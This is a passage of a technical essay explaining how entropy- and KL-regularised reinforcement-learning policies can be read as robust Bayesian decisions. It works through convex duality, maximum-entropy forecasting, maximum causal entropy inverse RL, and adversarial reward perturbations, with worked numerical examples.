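# Robust Bayes interpretations of entropy-regularised policies

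## Entropy-regularised policies and robust Bayesian decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. An entropy-regularised policy is a rule for acting that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. A related kind of policy maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from some reference behaviour. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, mention better exploration and robustness as reasons researchers use both. Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q*, cite numerical stability and a lower risk of settling too early on a degenerate policy.

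Convex duality makes the robustness motive mathematically precise. The regularised objective equals the value of a game against an imaginary adversary who alters the problem within limits, and the policy that maximises the objective is the agent's best defence. Statisticians call such decisions robust Bayes decisions, and they developed the theory for forecasting and inference.

### Policies, rewards and the two objectives

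The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The agent ordinarily seeks the policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

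Maximising expected value alone gives an agent no reason to randomise its actions. Within a state, expected value is linear in the action probabilities, so moving probability towards the best action never lowers it, and some deterministic policy is always optimal.

Shannon entropy measures how random a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

with natural logarithms. It is zero when one action has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n actions are equally likely. For two actions the maximum is 0.693. This quantity is policy entropy, the randomness of actions within a state. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with state entropy, the spread of visits over states. The two can come apart, since an agent can act very randomly at each step and still hover around the same few states.

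The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy departs from a fixed reference policy π0:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π0(a))

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π ever takes an action that π0 rules out.

For a single decision, the two objectives are then:

- entropy-regularised: Σ π(a) r(a) + τ H(π)
- KL-regularised: Σ π(a) r(a) − τ KL(π‖π0)

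The temperature τ sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness, or for staying close to the reference policy π0. If π0 is uniform over n actions, KL(π‖π0) equals log n − H(π), so the second objective is the first minus the constant τ log n.

The KL form is now familiar mainly from language models, where the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the reference policy is usually the model before this stage of training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same objective for training on human preferences and on answers that a program can check; only the source of the reward differs. Practical training algorithms optimise surrogates for this objective, so exact results about its optimum describe a trained model only approximately.

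### The solution for one decision

The optimal policy has a closed form, and the shortest route to it is the one that Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, take. Let Z = Σ π0(a) exp(r(a)/τ), and consider the policy

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

Now work out the divergence of an arbitrary policy π from this candidate. Taking the logarithm of π* splits it into three terms:

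KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π0) − (1/τ) Σ π(a) r(a) + log Z

Multiplying by τ and rearranging gives

Σ π(a) r(a) − τ KL(π‖π0) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*)

The left side is the KL-regularised objective. Only the last term on the right depends on π, and it vanishes exactly when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and the optimal value is τ log Z. Any other policy π falls short of this value by τ KL(π‖π*).

If the reference policy π0 is uniform, it cancels and leaves the softmax policy, whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r(a)/τ). The entropy-regularised objective has the same optimal policy, and its optimal value is τ log Σ exp(r(a)/τ), the log-sum-exp of the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives the entropy case using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Richemond and Maginnis identify the underlying formula as the Gibbs variational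 principle in physics and the Donsker-Varadhan formula in probability.

Take two actions with rewards 2 and 1, and set τ = 1. The softmax rule gives the better action a probability of 0.731 and the worse one 0.269. Here is what each objective makes of that policy:

| Objective | Policy | Expected reward | Regularisation term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 0.731, 0.269 | 1.731 | +0.582 | 2.313 |
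| KL penalty to the uniform policy | 0.731, 0.269 | 1.731 | −0.111 | 1.620 |

The two regularisers produce the same behaviour, but their values differ by log 2, or 0.693. One value lies above 2, the best available reward, and the other lies below it. Geist and colleagues note that, in general, the two regularisers share a softmax policy but lead to different smoothed maxima, log-sum-exp for the first and mellowmax for the second. The constant doesn't affect what the agent does, but it matters when someone reads the value as a worst case.

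Always taking the better action would score 2 under the entropy bonus and 1.307 under the KL penalty. Each score is 0.313 below the optimum for its objective, as the identity above implies.

The agent's policy depends on both the temperature τ and the reference policy. Raising an action's reward by τ multiplies its odds by e. If two actions' rewards differ by 1 and the reference policy is uniform, the agent takes the better action more than 99.99% of the time at τ = 0.1, but only 52.5% of the time at τ = 10. If the reference policy instead takes the better action 10% of the time, the KL-regularised policy at τ = 1 takes it only 23.2% of the time. A KL penalty therefore favours randomness only when the reference policy is itself random.

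### The soft Bellman recursion

When actions affect later states, the agent has to count future rewards and also future bonuses or penalties. Let V(s) be the best regularised value obtainable from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, leaving out the regularisation term for the current step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. In each state the agent then faces the single-decision problem again, with Q in place of r, so the earlier solution carries over:

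V(s) = τ log Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ)

For the entropy bonus, π0 is absent from both lines. These equations are the soft Bellman recursion, which replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman recursion with a log-sum-exp that tends to the maximum as τ goes to zero.

The recursion has exactly one bounded solution. Kang's proof uses the fact that if no Q-value changes by more than δ, the log-sum-exp changes by at most δ. Discounting reduces this bound to γδ, so each pass through the recursion multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and repeated passes converge to the solution from any starting point.

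Geist and colleagues show that, with n actions in each state, the regularised policy's ordinary discounted reward is at most τ log n/(1 − γ) below the best achievable. If the two-action choice repeats forever with γ = 0.9, the best ordinary total is 20. The softmax policy gets 17.31, a loss of 2.69 against a bound of 6.93. Its regularised value is 23.13 with the entropy bonus and 16.20 with the KL penalty.

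The two objectives still give the same policy here, because the process never ends and every state offers the same number of actions. If one action could end the process, the policies might differ. The reward per step is τ log n higher with the entropy bonus than with the KL penalty to the uniform policy, so an agent with the entropy bonus has more reason to keep going.

### Bayes acts and robust Bayes acts

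In statistical decision theory, a decision maker picks an act a, then learns the outcome x and suffers the loss L(x, a). If the outcome follows a known distribution P, each act has an expected loss L(P, a), and a Bayes act minimises this loss. Randomising between acts cannot improve on the best single act, since an average of expected losses is never below the smallest of them.

Often nobody can name one distribution with confidence. Suppose the decision maker knows only that P belongs to a set of candidates, Γ. The robust Bayes act, also called the Gamma-minimax act, is the one with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. It attains

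min over ζ of max over P in Γ of L(P, ζ)

where ζ may be a random mixture of acts. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, describe the criterion as a compromise between Bayesian and frequentist decision theory.

One of their examples, recast as a bet on a coin, shows how the change makes randomising useful. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. If Γ contains every possible bias of the coin, guessing heads has a worst-case expected loss of 1, and so does guessing tails. Choosing the guess by tossing a second, fair coin lowers the worst case to 1/2, because the expected loss is then 1/2 whatever the bias.

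Uncertainty about P does not always make a random act optimal. Suppose the decision maker knows that the probability of heads lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The robust Bayes act is then to guess heads, with a worst-case loss of 0.4. Whether a random act is optimal depends on which distributions Γ contains. This matters for softmax policies, which give some probability to every action the reference allows. To interpret such a policy as a robust decision, one needs an adversary against whom that particular mixture is the best reply.

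The robust Bayes problem is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's loss is the other's gain. The decision maker picks ζ, and an opponent, by convention called Nature, picks P from Γ. A saddle point is a pair (P*, ζ*) from which neither player gains by moving alone:

L(P, ζ*) ≤ L(P*, ζ*) ≤ L(P*, ζ) for every P in Γ and every ζ

In the game where any bias is possible, the saddle point pairs a fair coin with a guess of heads or tails with equal probability, and the value is 1/2. When a saddle point exists, the order of play does not affect the value. Grünwald and Dawid prove that one exists whenever there are finitely many outcomes and acts, the losses are bounded, and Γ is closed and convex (it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members).

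At a saddle point, the robust act is also a Bayes act against P*, the least favourable distribution in Γ. A cautious decision maker therefore chooses an act that an ordinary Bayesian who believed P* might also choose. However, a Bayes act against P* need not be robust. When P* is a fair coin, every guess is a Bayes act but only the even mixture is robust, so finding the worst-case distribution does not always determine which act to choose.

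Entropy enters this theory through log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Under log loss and suitable conditions on Γ, the robust Bayes forecast is the distribution in Γ with the most entropy. Robust reinforcement learning has the same structure, except that the agent picks a policy and the adversary picks rewards or dynamics from a robust set. For an adversary that picks rewards, *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as a dynamic zero-sum game in which the agent maximises return and the adversary minimises it.

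### The convex conjugate

One tool turns a regularised objective into a game. For a convex penalty Ω on policies, the convex conjugate Ω* is a function of a list of action values q:

Ω*(q) = max over π of [Σ π(a) q(a) − Ω(π)]

The single-decision solution above was already a conjugate calculation. The conjugate of τ KL(π‖π0) is τ log Σ π0(a) exp(q(a)/τ), and the conjugate of −τ H(π) is the log-sum-exp, τ log Σ exp(q(a)/τ). The gradient of the conjugate with respect to q is the optimal policy. In the example with the entropy bonus, raising the first reward from 2 to 2.01 raises the value by about 0.0073, which is the 0.01 increase multiplied by the first action's probability, 0.731.

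The reason an adversary appears is geometric. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines and touches each one somewhere, so its height at any point is the greatest height that any tangent line reaches there. A convex penalty on policies is likewise the maximum of a family of linear functions, provided it is well behaved at its boundary, as both penalties here are. A linear function of a policy is an expected reward plus a constant. Writing Δ for the reward in question, and letting the conjugate supply the constant:

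Ω(π) = max over Δ of [Σ π(a) Δ(a) − Ω*(Δ)]

Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum with the signs reversed. The regularised problem therefore becomes

max over π of [Σ π(a) r(a) − Ω(π)] = max over π of min over Δ of [Σ π(a)(r(a) − Δ(a)) + Ω*(Δ)]

The left side has one player and the right side has two. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) interpret Δ as a reward perturbation, the amount an imagined adversary subtracts from the nominal reward (the agent's original reward function).

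This derivation is purely algebraic and holds whether or not anyone doubts the reward. It is also not specific to entropy, since *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that any proper convex regulariser corresponds to a set of rewards defined by its conjugate. The order of reasoning differs from robust Bayes, where the decision maker first specifies which distributions are plausible and then looks for a safe act. Here the penalty comes first and determines the adversary's options.

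People draw different conclusions from such equalities. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, present their results as formal guarantees for a method already in wide use. Grünwald and Dawid are more cautious about their theorem. They say it might justify maximising entropy to readers who already accept robust Bayes as a principle, and they warn that minimax criteria have their own problems. When an objective equals the value of such a game, what must one assume about the adversary, and does that assumption give a reason to adopt the objective?

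## Maximum entropy as the safest forecast under log loss

Entropy first appeared in robust Bayes theory in work on forecasting under log loss. Grünwald and Dawid trace the link between robust forecasts and maximum entropy back at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979, and remark that few people had noticed it since. Topsøe posed the problem as one of assigning binary codewords to outcomes so that messages stay short on average when the frequency of each outcome is unknown. A codeword of k bits corresponds to a forecast probability of 2⁻ᵏ, so the average message length is the expected log loss in bits.

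### The equaliser proof

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the forecaster knows only that some quantity t(x) has average m. Γ then contains every distribution P with E_P[t(X)] = m. The forecaster announces a distribution q and loses −log q(x) when x happens. If outcomes really follow P, the expected loss is

E_P[−log q(X)] = H(P) + KL(P‖q)

If the forecaster knows P, the best forecast is therefore P itself, with an expected log loss of H(P). If Nature had to commit first and in public, it would choose P*, the distribution in Γ with the highest entropy, because P* gives even a fully informed forecaster the highest expected loss. The theorem is that a forecaster who must commit first should also announce P*.

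The proof starts from a distribution of exponential form,

p*(x) = exp(a + b t(x))

where the constants a and b make the probabilities sum to one and give t the average m. Such constants exist whenever m lies strictly between the smallest and largest values of t. The log loss of this forecast is −a − b t(x), which is linear in t(x). Every P in Γ gives t(X) the same average, so

E_P[−log p*(X)] = −a − bm for every P in Γ

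Grünwald and Dawid call a forecast with this property an equaliser rule. Since P* is in Γ, the constant on the right must equal H(P*).

Both halves of the theorem follow. For any P in Γ, the entropy H(P) is the lowest loss that any forecast can achieve against P, so it cannot exceed the loss of p*, which is H(P*). Hence P* has the most entropy. The worst-case loss of any forecast q is at least its loss against P*, which is H(P*) + KL(P*‖q). This exceeds H(P*) unless q = p*. Since the expected loss of p* is never above H(P*), p* is the unique minimax forecast. The argument doesn't require q to satisfy the constraint, so it proves that the safest forecast has average m rather than assuming it.

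### Jaynes's die

The physicist E. T. Jaynes illustrated maximum entropy with a die whose throws average 4.5 instead of a fair die's 3.5. Here t(x) is the number on the face, and the solution has b = 0.371, so each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the face numbered one lower. The probabilities of faces one to six are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. The loss falls from 2.912 nats for a one to 1.057 for a six.

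The maximum entropy forecast has an expected loss of 1.614 nats per throw for any six-sided die whose average is 4.5. The loss is the same whether the die lands equally often on four and five, equally often on three and six, or on one 30% of the time and six the rest. A forecaster who gave four and five probability one half each would lose only 0.693 nats if that were right, but a single three would make the loss infinite. The uniform forecast loses log 6, or 1.792 nats, so knowing the average reduces the expected loss by 0.178 nats per throw.

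That last figure has a direct interpretation in gambling. Suppose a bookmaker returns six times the stake on whichever face comes up, and at each throw a gambler bets all her wealth, placing a fraction q(x) on each face x. Her wealth is multiplied by 6q(x) when face x comes up, so its logarithm grows by log 6 minus her log loss. If she bets in proportion to p*, her expected log growth is 0.178 per throw, or about 19.5% compounded, under every distribution with an average of 4.5. Grünwald and Dawid name coding and this kind of betting, called Kelly gambling, as problems where log loss is clearly the right loss.

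We can also score the forecaster relative to a reference forecast p0 by subtracting p0's log loss from hers. The same equaliser proof shows that the safest forecast is then p0(x) exp(b t(x)), rescaled to sum to one. Minimising KL(P‖p0) over Γ replaces maximising entropy. When p0 is uniform, the gambler's guaranteed growth equals the KL divergence of P* from p0.

### Conditions on the set of distributions

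The proof above relies on Γ fixing an average. For other sets, Grünwald and Dawid require Γ to be convex, and a set with two members shows why. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.1 or 0.9. Both distributions have entropy 0.325, but a forecaster who announces one when the other is true has an expected loss of 2.083. The safest forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 0.693, but it lies outside Γ. If Γ also includes mixtures of the two, it contains every probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the safest forecast, 0.5, is also its maximum-entropy distribution.

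Closure matters less, because a safest forecast can exist even when no member of Γ has the most entropy. If the forecaster knows only that heads has a probability strictly above 0.6, every member of Γ has less entropy than some other member nearer to 0.6. The safest forecast is still 0.6, which is on the boundary of Γ but not in it.

The minimax theorem for bounded losses does not cover log loss, which is infinite when something happens that the forecast ruled out. Grünwald and Dawid prove more general theorems that require three conditions besides convexity. Entropy must be finite throughout Γ and bounded above, the loss must satisfy a continuity condition, and either some member of Γ must attain the maximum entropy or Γ must be tight, meaning roughly that probability cannot drift off to infinity.

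These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. None of the general theorems applies to the set of all distributions on the real line with mean 0 and variance 1, but the equaliser argument works directly because the standard normal density has an expected log loss of 1.419 under every such distribution, including discrete ones. However, the forecaster must use the usual formula for the density at every point. Halving the density only at +1 and −1 leaves the normal distribution unchanged, and the altered density is still a Bayes act against it, but the change adds log 2 to the expected loss if X is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

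### Other losses have other entropies

Most decision makers do not suffer log loss. For a general loss L, Grünwald and Dawid define the generalised entropy of P as the smallest expected loss that any act can achieve against it:

H_L(P) = min over a of L(P, a)

Under log loss, the generalised entropy is Shannon entropy. Under squared error, it is the variance. If a wrong guess loses 1 and a right one loses 0, it is one minus the largest probability. For the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the forecast and what happened (1 for the actual outcome, 0 for the rest), it is 1 − Σ p(x)². Under regularity conditions like those above, the theorem also holds for other losses, so the distribution in Γ with the most generalised entropy has a Bayes act that is robust against the whole of Γ.

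Different losses pick different distributions from the same set. For the die, the forecast that is safest under the Brier score rises in equal steps from face to face instead of equal ratios:

| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Worst-case log loss | Worst-case Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Shannon entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 | 0.823 |
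| Most Brier entropy | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.942 | 0.776 |

The two can also differ in which outcomes they rule out. Grünwald and Dawid consider a variable that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 and has a known average. If the average is 0.75, the safest forecast under log loss gives −1 a probability of 0.038, while the safest under the Brier score gives it zero. The Brier score is bounded, so a forecaster who rules out an outcome that then occurs suffers only a limited loss.

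Picking the wrong entropy can lead to the wrong act. Suppose the chance of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Carrying an umbrella incurs a loss of 1.1 whether or not it rains, and going without incurs a loss of 2 only if it rains. The distribution with the most Shannon entropy has a 0.5 chance of rain. Under that distribution, going without has an expected loss of 1.0, so a planner who adopts it leaves the umbrella at home. But if the chance of rain is 0.6, the expected loss of going without is 1.2. Carrying the umbrella always has a loss of 1.1, and mixing the two acts raises the worst-case expected loss, so the robust act is to carry the umbrella.

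The generalised entropy for this decision is the smaller of 1.1 and twice the chance of rain. It reaches its maximum of 1.1 when the chance is from 0.55 to 0.6, a range that excludes 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to take an umbrella, although it is still the safest forecast under log loss, with a loss of 0.693 whether or not it rains.

### Nature's entropy and the agent's

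In all of these examples the entropy belongs to Nature's distribution, and it is large because uncertainty raises the decision maker's expected loss. The person with the umbrella prepares for very uncertain weather but does not randomise. The forecaster announces a probability distribution, but Grünwald and Dawid treat this as a single definite act. Randomising would only hurt her, because under log loss the average of two forecasts has a lower expected loss than a coin toss between them.

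When the robust act is random, its probabilities need not resemble Nature's. Suppose the variable with values −1, 0 and 1 now has an average of 0.25, and the decision maker has to guess its value, losing 1 if wrong. Nature's worst distribution gives the three values probabilities of 0.167, 0.417 and 0.417. The robust guess is 0 a third of the time, 1 two thirds of the time, and never −1. Its expected loss is 0.583 under every distribution with the right average. Guessing with Nature's probabilities would be a mistake, because it would mean sometimes guessing −1, which is not a best reply to that distribution.

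Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for the entropy of a policy's own actions, but the theorem for log loss contains no such bonus. The agent's action probabilities can take the place of Nature's distribution in the theorem only if we change the problem so that someone is forecasting the agent's actions.

### Forecasting a sequence of actions

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) takes this approach. Its forecaster watches someone act in a Markov decision process with known dynamics and tries to predict that person's actions. Work in this field, inverse reinforcement learning, usually tries to recover the reward function behind observed behaviour. That problem alone has no unique answer, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

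The forecaster therefore picks features of states and actions, measures their average totals in the demonstrations, and requires her model to reproduce only those averages. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model of that driver should produce the same expected totals for the same trips. Many models do, including one in which the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles until the totals match. Maximising entropy selects a model that favours no route more than the totals require.

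With random dynamics, the forecaster has to be careful about which entropy to maximise. An ordinary conditional distribution of actions given states would let each action depend on states that have not happened yet. Causal conditioning, marked here by a double bar, lets it depend only on the past and present:

P(A‖S) = Π P(aₜ | s₁…sₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

The causal entropy is the expected value of −log P(A‖S). Suppose a traveller at a fork goes left or right with equal probability, and each road leads to a different town. Someone who knows which town the traveller reached has no uncertainty about the turn, so the ordinary conditional entropy is zero. The causal entropy is log 2, the uncertainty of a forecaster at the fork who doesn't yet know the town.

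Maximising causal entropy subject to the feature averages gives the same soft Bellman recursion as the entropy bonus, with τ = 1, no discounting, and V = 0 after the last step. θ·F(s, a) takes the place of the reward, where F(s, a) lists the features of a step and θ contains the Lagrange multipliers on the averages. The forecaster finds θ by gradient steps, raising the weight on any feature whose average under her model is too low. Ziebart and colleagues assume that some policy can achieve the required averages and that the model gives every action positive probability.

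The derivation does not require the demonstrator to have a reward. With one state, six actions numbered one to six and an observed average of 4.5, the recursion gives the distribution from Jaynes's die problem, with θ = 0.371. A die has no goals, but θ is still formally a reward per pip.

Ziebart and colleagues then prove that the maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case log loss over all behaviour with the observed feature averages. The equaliser argument shows why. By the recursion, the log loss at a single step is

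−log π(a|s) = V(s) − θ·F(s, a) − E[V(s′)]

Now add the steps up and average over any behaviour whatever in the same environment. The expected value of the next state, subtracted at one step, cancels with the value of that state at the following step. What remains is

expected total log loss = E[V(s₁)] − θ·E[total features]

The maximum entropy forecast has the same expected log loss for every behaviour that matches the given averages. This holds only if the forecaster has the environment's dynamics right, so the guarantee covers uncertainty about the person's policy but not about the environment.

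An earlier method for random dynamics maximised a different entropy and then averaged out the future states. It lacks the worst-case guarantee under log loss, and it overvalues unlikely good outcomes. For example, if an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a state worth 0, the causal recursion values the next state at 0.1. The older method values it at log(0.01 e¹⁰ + 0.99), about 5.4, as if the agent could choose the better outcome for a penalty of about 4.6. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated games in which three agents chase or avoid one another on a four-by-four grid, and the causal model consistently predicted moves better.

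### Predicting taxi routes

The best-known test of this approach came before the causal version. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used satellite positioning data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. It represented the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states, and maximised the entropy of whole routes. This is equivalent to the causal version here because a turn on a road map determines the next road segment, which makes the entropy of a route equal to the causal entropy of its turns.

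They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of each road type and the number of left turns. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model was given the start and destination and had to predict the route between them.

| Model | Distance shared with actual route | Routes at least 90% matched | Average log probability of actual route |
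|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Softmax over each turn's best onward cost | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under the softmax model's costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model's lead was statistically significant on every measure. On matched routes, the model beat its closest rival by only about two percentage points. In log probability, the measure the theorem concerns, it led by 1.06 nats, so it typically gave the actual route nearly three times the probability that the rival did.

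The softmax alternative is the most informative comparison because it also gives random behaviour and differs from the maximum entropy policy only in how it values the future. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. The softmax alternative assigns both first turns the same value and takes each with probability one half, so the two routes that share a turn get 25% each and the third gets 50%. The maximum entropy recursion assigns the shared turn a value log 2 higher, so each route gets a probability of one third.

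Ziebart and colleagues' *Navigate Like a Cabbie* reported larger gains with added features for traffic, time of day and individual road segments, and with 80% of the trips used for training. Given the destination, the model predicted the next turn correctly 93.2% of the time, against 86.2% for the best model based on the frequency of past turns. Its log loss per turn was 0.201, against 0.319 for that model. For whole routes, 61.0% of its predictions matched at least 90% of the distance, against 44.0% for the fastest route.

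The results were less clear when the model had to guess the destination. After 10% of a trip, its average error was 6.70 kilometres, compared with 7.74 for the best version of an existing system called Predestination. By 60% of the trip, Predestination had a slightly lower average error, at 4.46 kilometres compared with 4.70.

These forecasts are good for drivers who resemble those in the training data, but they do not test the worst-case guarantee. That would require drivers who are as hard to predict as the feature averages permit. Part of the advantage over the turn-frequency models also has little to do with entropy. Unlike a table of past turns, a model that learns which road types drivers prefer can predict a trip nobody has made before.

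### A Brier-score version

If Shannon entropy is the right entropy only for log loss, a different score should produce a different model of behaviour. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, worked out the Brier-score case. In each state their entropy is ½(1 − Σ π(a|s)²), half the generalised entropy that Grünwald and Dawid attach to the Brier score, and a discounted sum adds it up over time. Maximising it under the same feature constraints gives a sparsemax policy:

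π(a|s) = max(Q(s, a)/τ − κ(s), 0)

The threshold κ(s) makes the probabilities sum to one, and any action whose scaled value falls below it gets a probability of exactly zero. With two actions worth 2 and 1, sparsemax at τ = 2 gives the better one a probability of 0.75, while softmax gives it 0.622. At τ = 1, sparsemax always takes the better action.

Lee and colleagues object that softmax puts too much probability on actions an expert would never take, particularly when there are many of them. Suppose one action is worth 5 more than each of 1,000 others. At τ = 1, softmax takes the good action only 12.9% of the time, because the small probabilities of the poor ones add up. Sparsemax always takes the good action. Their robustness theorem has the same form as the one for log loss, with the sparsemax policy minimising the worst-case expected Brier score over all behaviour that matches the expert's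 features. They present it as a direct extension of Grünwald and Dawid's results to sequences.

The worst-case argument leads to softmax under log loss and to sparsemax under the Brier score, so the policy it supports depends on the loss used to score the forecaster.

### From forecasting behaviour to choosing it

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe the approach as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. The forecaster bears the loss, so an unlikely turn by a driver worsens the forecaster's score without making the driver's journey any worse.

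In the earlier example, two actions have rewards 2 and 1. If an observer sees someone take the better action 73.1% of the time, she should forecast probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, since a forecast of certainty would eventually incur an infinite loss. If she then has to act for the same rewards, choosing actions with those probabilities earns her 1.731 on average, while always taking the better action earns 2, so the accuracy of her forecast gives her no reason to act that way.

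One possible reason to match a demonstrator's expected features comes from imitation learning. Suppose an imitator knows only that the demonstrator's reward function is a weighted sum of the features, and is content to do as well as the demonstrator. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed that any policy with the same expected features then earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights. If the weights could be anything, a policy with different expected features does worse than the demonstrator under some of them, so matching is also the cautious choice.

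However, Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, attributes this performance guarantee to feature matching itself. Entropy plays no part in it. If two routes have identical features, a forecaster has to split her probability between them to be safe, but a driver can take the same one every day and lose nothing.

To control a simulated helicopter, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the maximum causal entropy model to five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. They then used the optimal controller for the learned cost function instead of the model's random policy. This controller did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, a result that relies on the true cost being quadratic.

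The Kelly gambler has a reason to use the maximum entropy distribution herself. Her return depends on the logarithm of the share she staked on what happened, so she suffers log loss on her own allocation. But an agent with ordinary rewards gets the same reward for an action however likely it was to take that action. The robust Bayes argument would recommend a random policy to such an agent only if the reward for an action depended on the probability that the policy gives it.

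## Entropy regularisation as protection against a changed reward

Suppose an adversary sees the policy π, but not the action the agent will draw from it, and subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action a. The reward for an action can then depend on how likely the agent was to take it. With the right limit on Δ, the agent's worst-case expected reward is exactly the KL-regularised objective, so maximising this objective gives the agent the best guarantee against the adversary.

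### The limit on the adversary

Brekelmans and colleagues show that the right limit is a single inequality:

Σ π0(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

For every policy π, it gives

Σ π(a) r(a) − τ KL(π‖π0) = min over allowed Δ of Σ π(a)(r(a) − Δ(a))

A short proof uses the numbers ρ(a) = π0(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ). The inequality holds exactly when these numbers add up to at most one. Solving for the perturbation gives Δ(a) = τ log(ρ(a)/π0(a)), so the adversary's expected take is

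Σ π(a) Δ(a) = τ KL(π‖π0) − τ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a))

The last sum is never negative when ρ adds up to at most one, and it is zero only if ρ = π. The adversary can therefore take at most τ KL(π‖π0) on average, and it does so by choosing

Δ(a) = τ log(π(a)/π0(a))

This worst case lowers the reward of any action that the policy makes more likely than the reference policy π0 does, and raises the reward of any action that it makes less likely. If the agent follows π0 itself, the adversary cannot lower its expected reward.

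The proof also links this game to forecasting. If ρ sums to one, it is a forecast of the agent's action, and Δ(a) is τ times the amount by which that forecast beats π0 on log loss. The adversary is like a Kelly gambler betting on the agent's next action at odds set by π0. Its best forecast is the policy itself, so the agent loses τ units of reward for each nat by which it is more predictable than π0 would suggest.

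Randomising helps only because the adversary has to choose Δ before the agent draws an action. If the adversary could see the action a first, it could reduce the reward of that action by almost τ log(1/π0(a)), and a deterministic policy would be optimal for the agent.

### The saddle point

In the earlier example with rewards 2 and 1, τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the softmax policy takes the better action with probability 0.731. The worst-case perturbation lowers the reward of that action by log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 and raises the reward of the other by −log(0.269/0.5) = 0.620. Both actions are then worth 1.620, which is also the value of the KL-regularised objective.

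The tie holds in general. The optimal policy is π*(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/τ)/Z, so τ log(π*(a)/π0(a)) equals r(a) − τ log Z. Subtracting this from r(a) leaves τ log Z for every action. Every action that the policy uses therefore has the same value against the worst-case adversary, a property game theorists call indifference.

The softmax policy and this worst-case perturbation form a saddle point. By the equality above, the softmax policy earns at least 1.620 under any allowed perturbation. Under the worst-case perturbation, no policy earns more than 1.620, because both actions give a reward of exactly 1.620.

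Here is what three policies earn as the adversary takes more from the better action, adding as little as it can to the other:

| Taken from better action | Added to other action | Softmax policy | Always the better action | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.731 | 2.000 | 1.500 |
| 0.200 | 0.250 | 1.652 | 1.800 | 1.525 |
| 0.380 | 0.620 | 1.620 | 1.620 | 1.620 |
| 0.600 | 1.727 | 1.757 | 1.400 | 2.063 |

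The softmax policy's reward falls to a minimum of 1.620 and then rises. An agent that always takes the better action does well against mild perturbations, but its reward can fall almost to 1.307. The even mixture's reward never drops below 1.5. The softmax policy has the highest reward in none of these rows, but its worst-case reward is higher than any other policy's.

### Why decreases come with increases

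Each action contributes π0(a) to the sum in the inequality if its reward is unchanged, more if its reward falls, and less if it rises. The reference probabilities already add up to one, so the adversary can lower one reward only by raising another.

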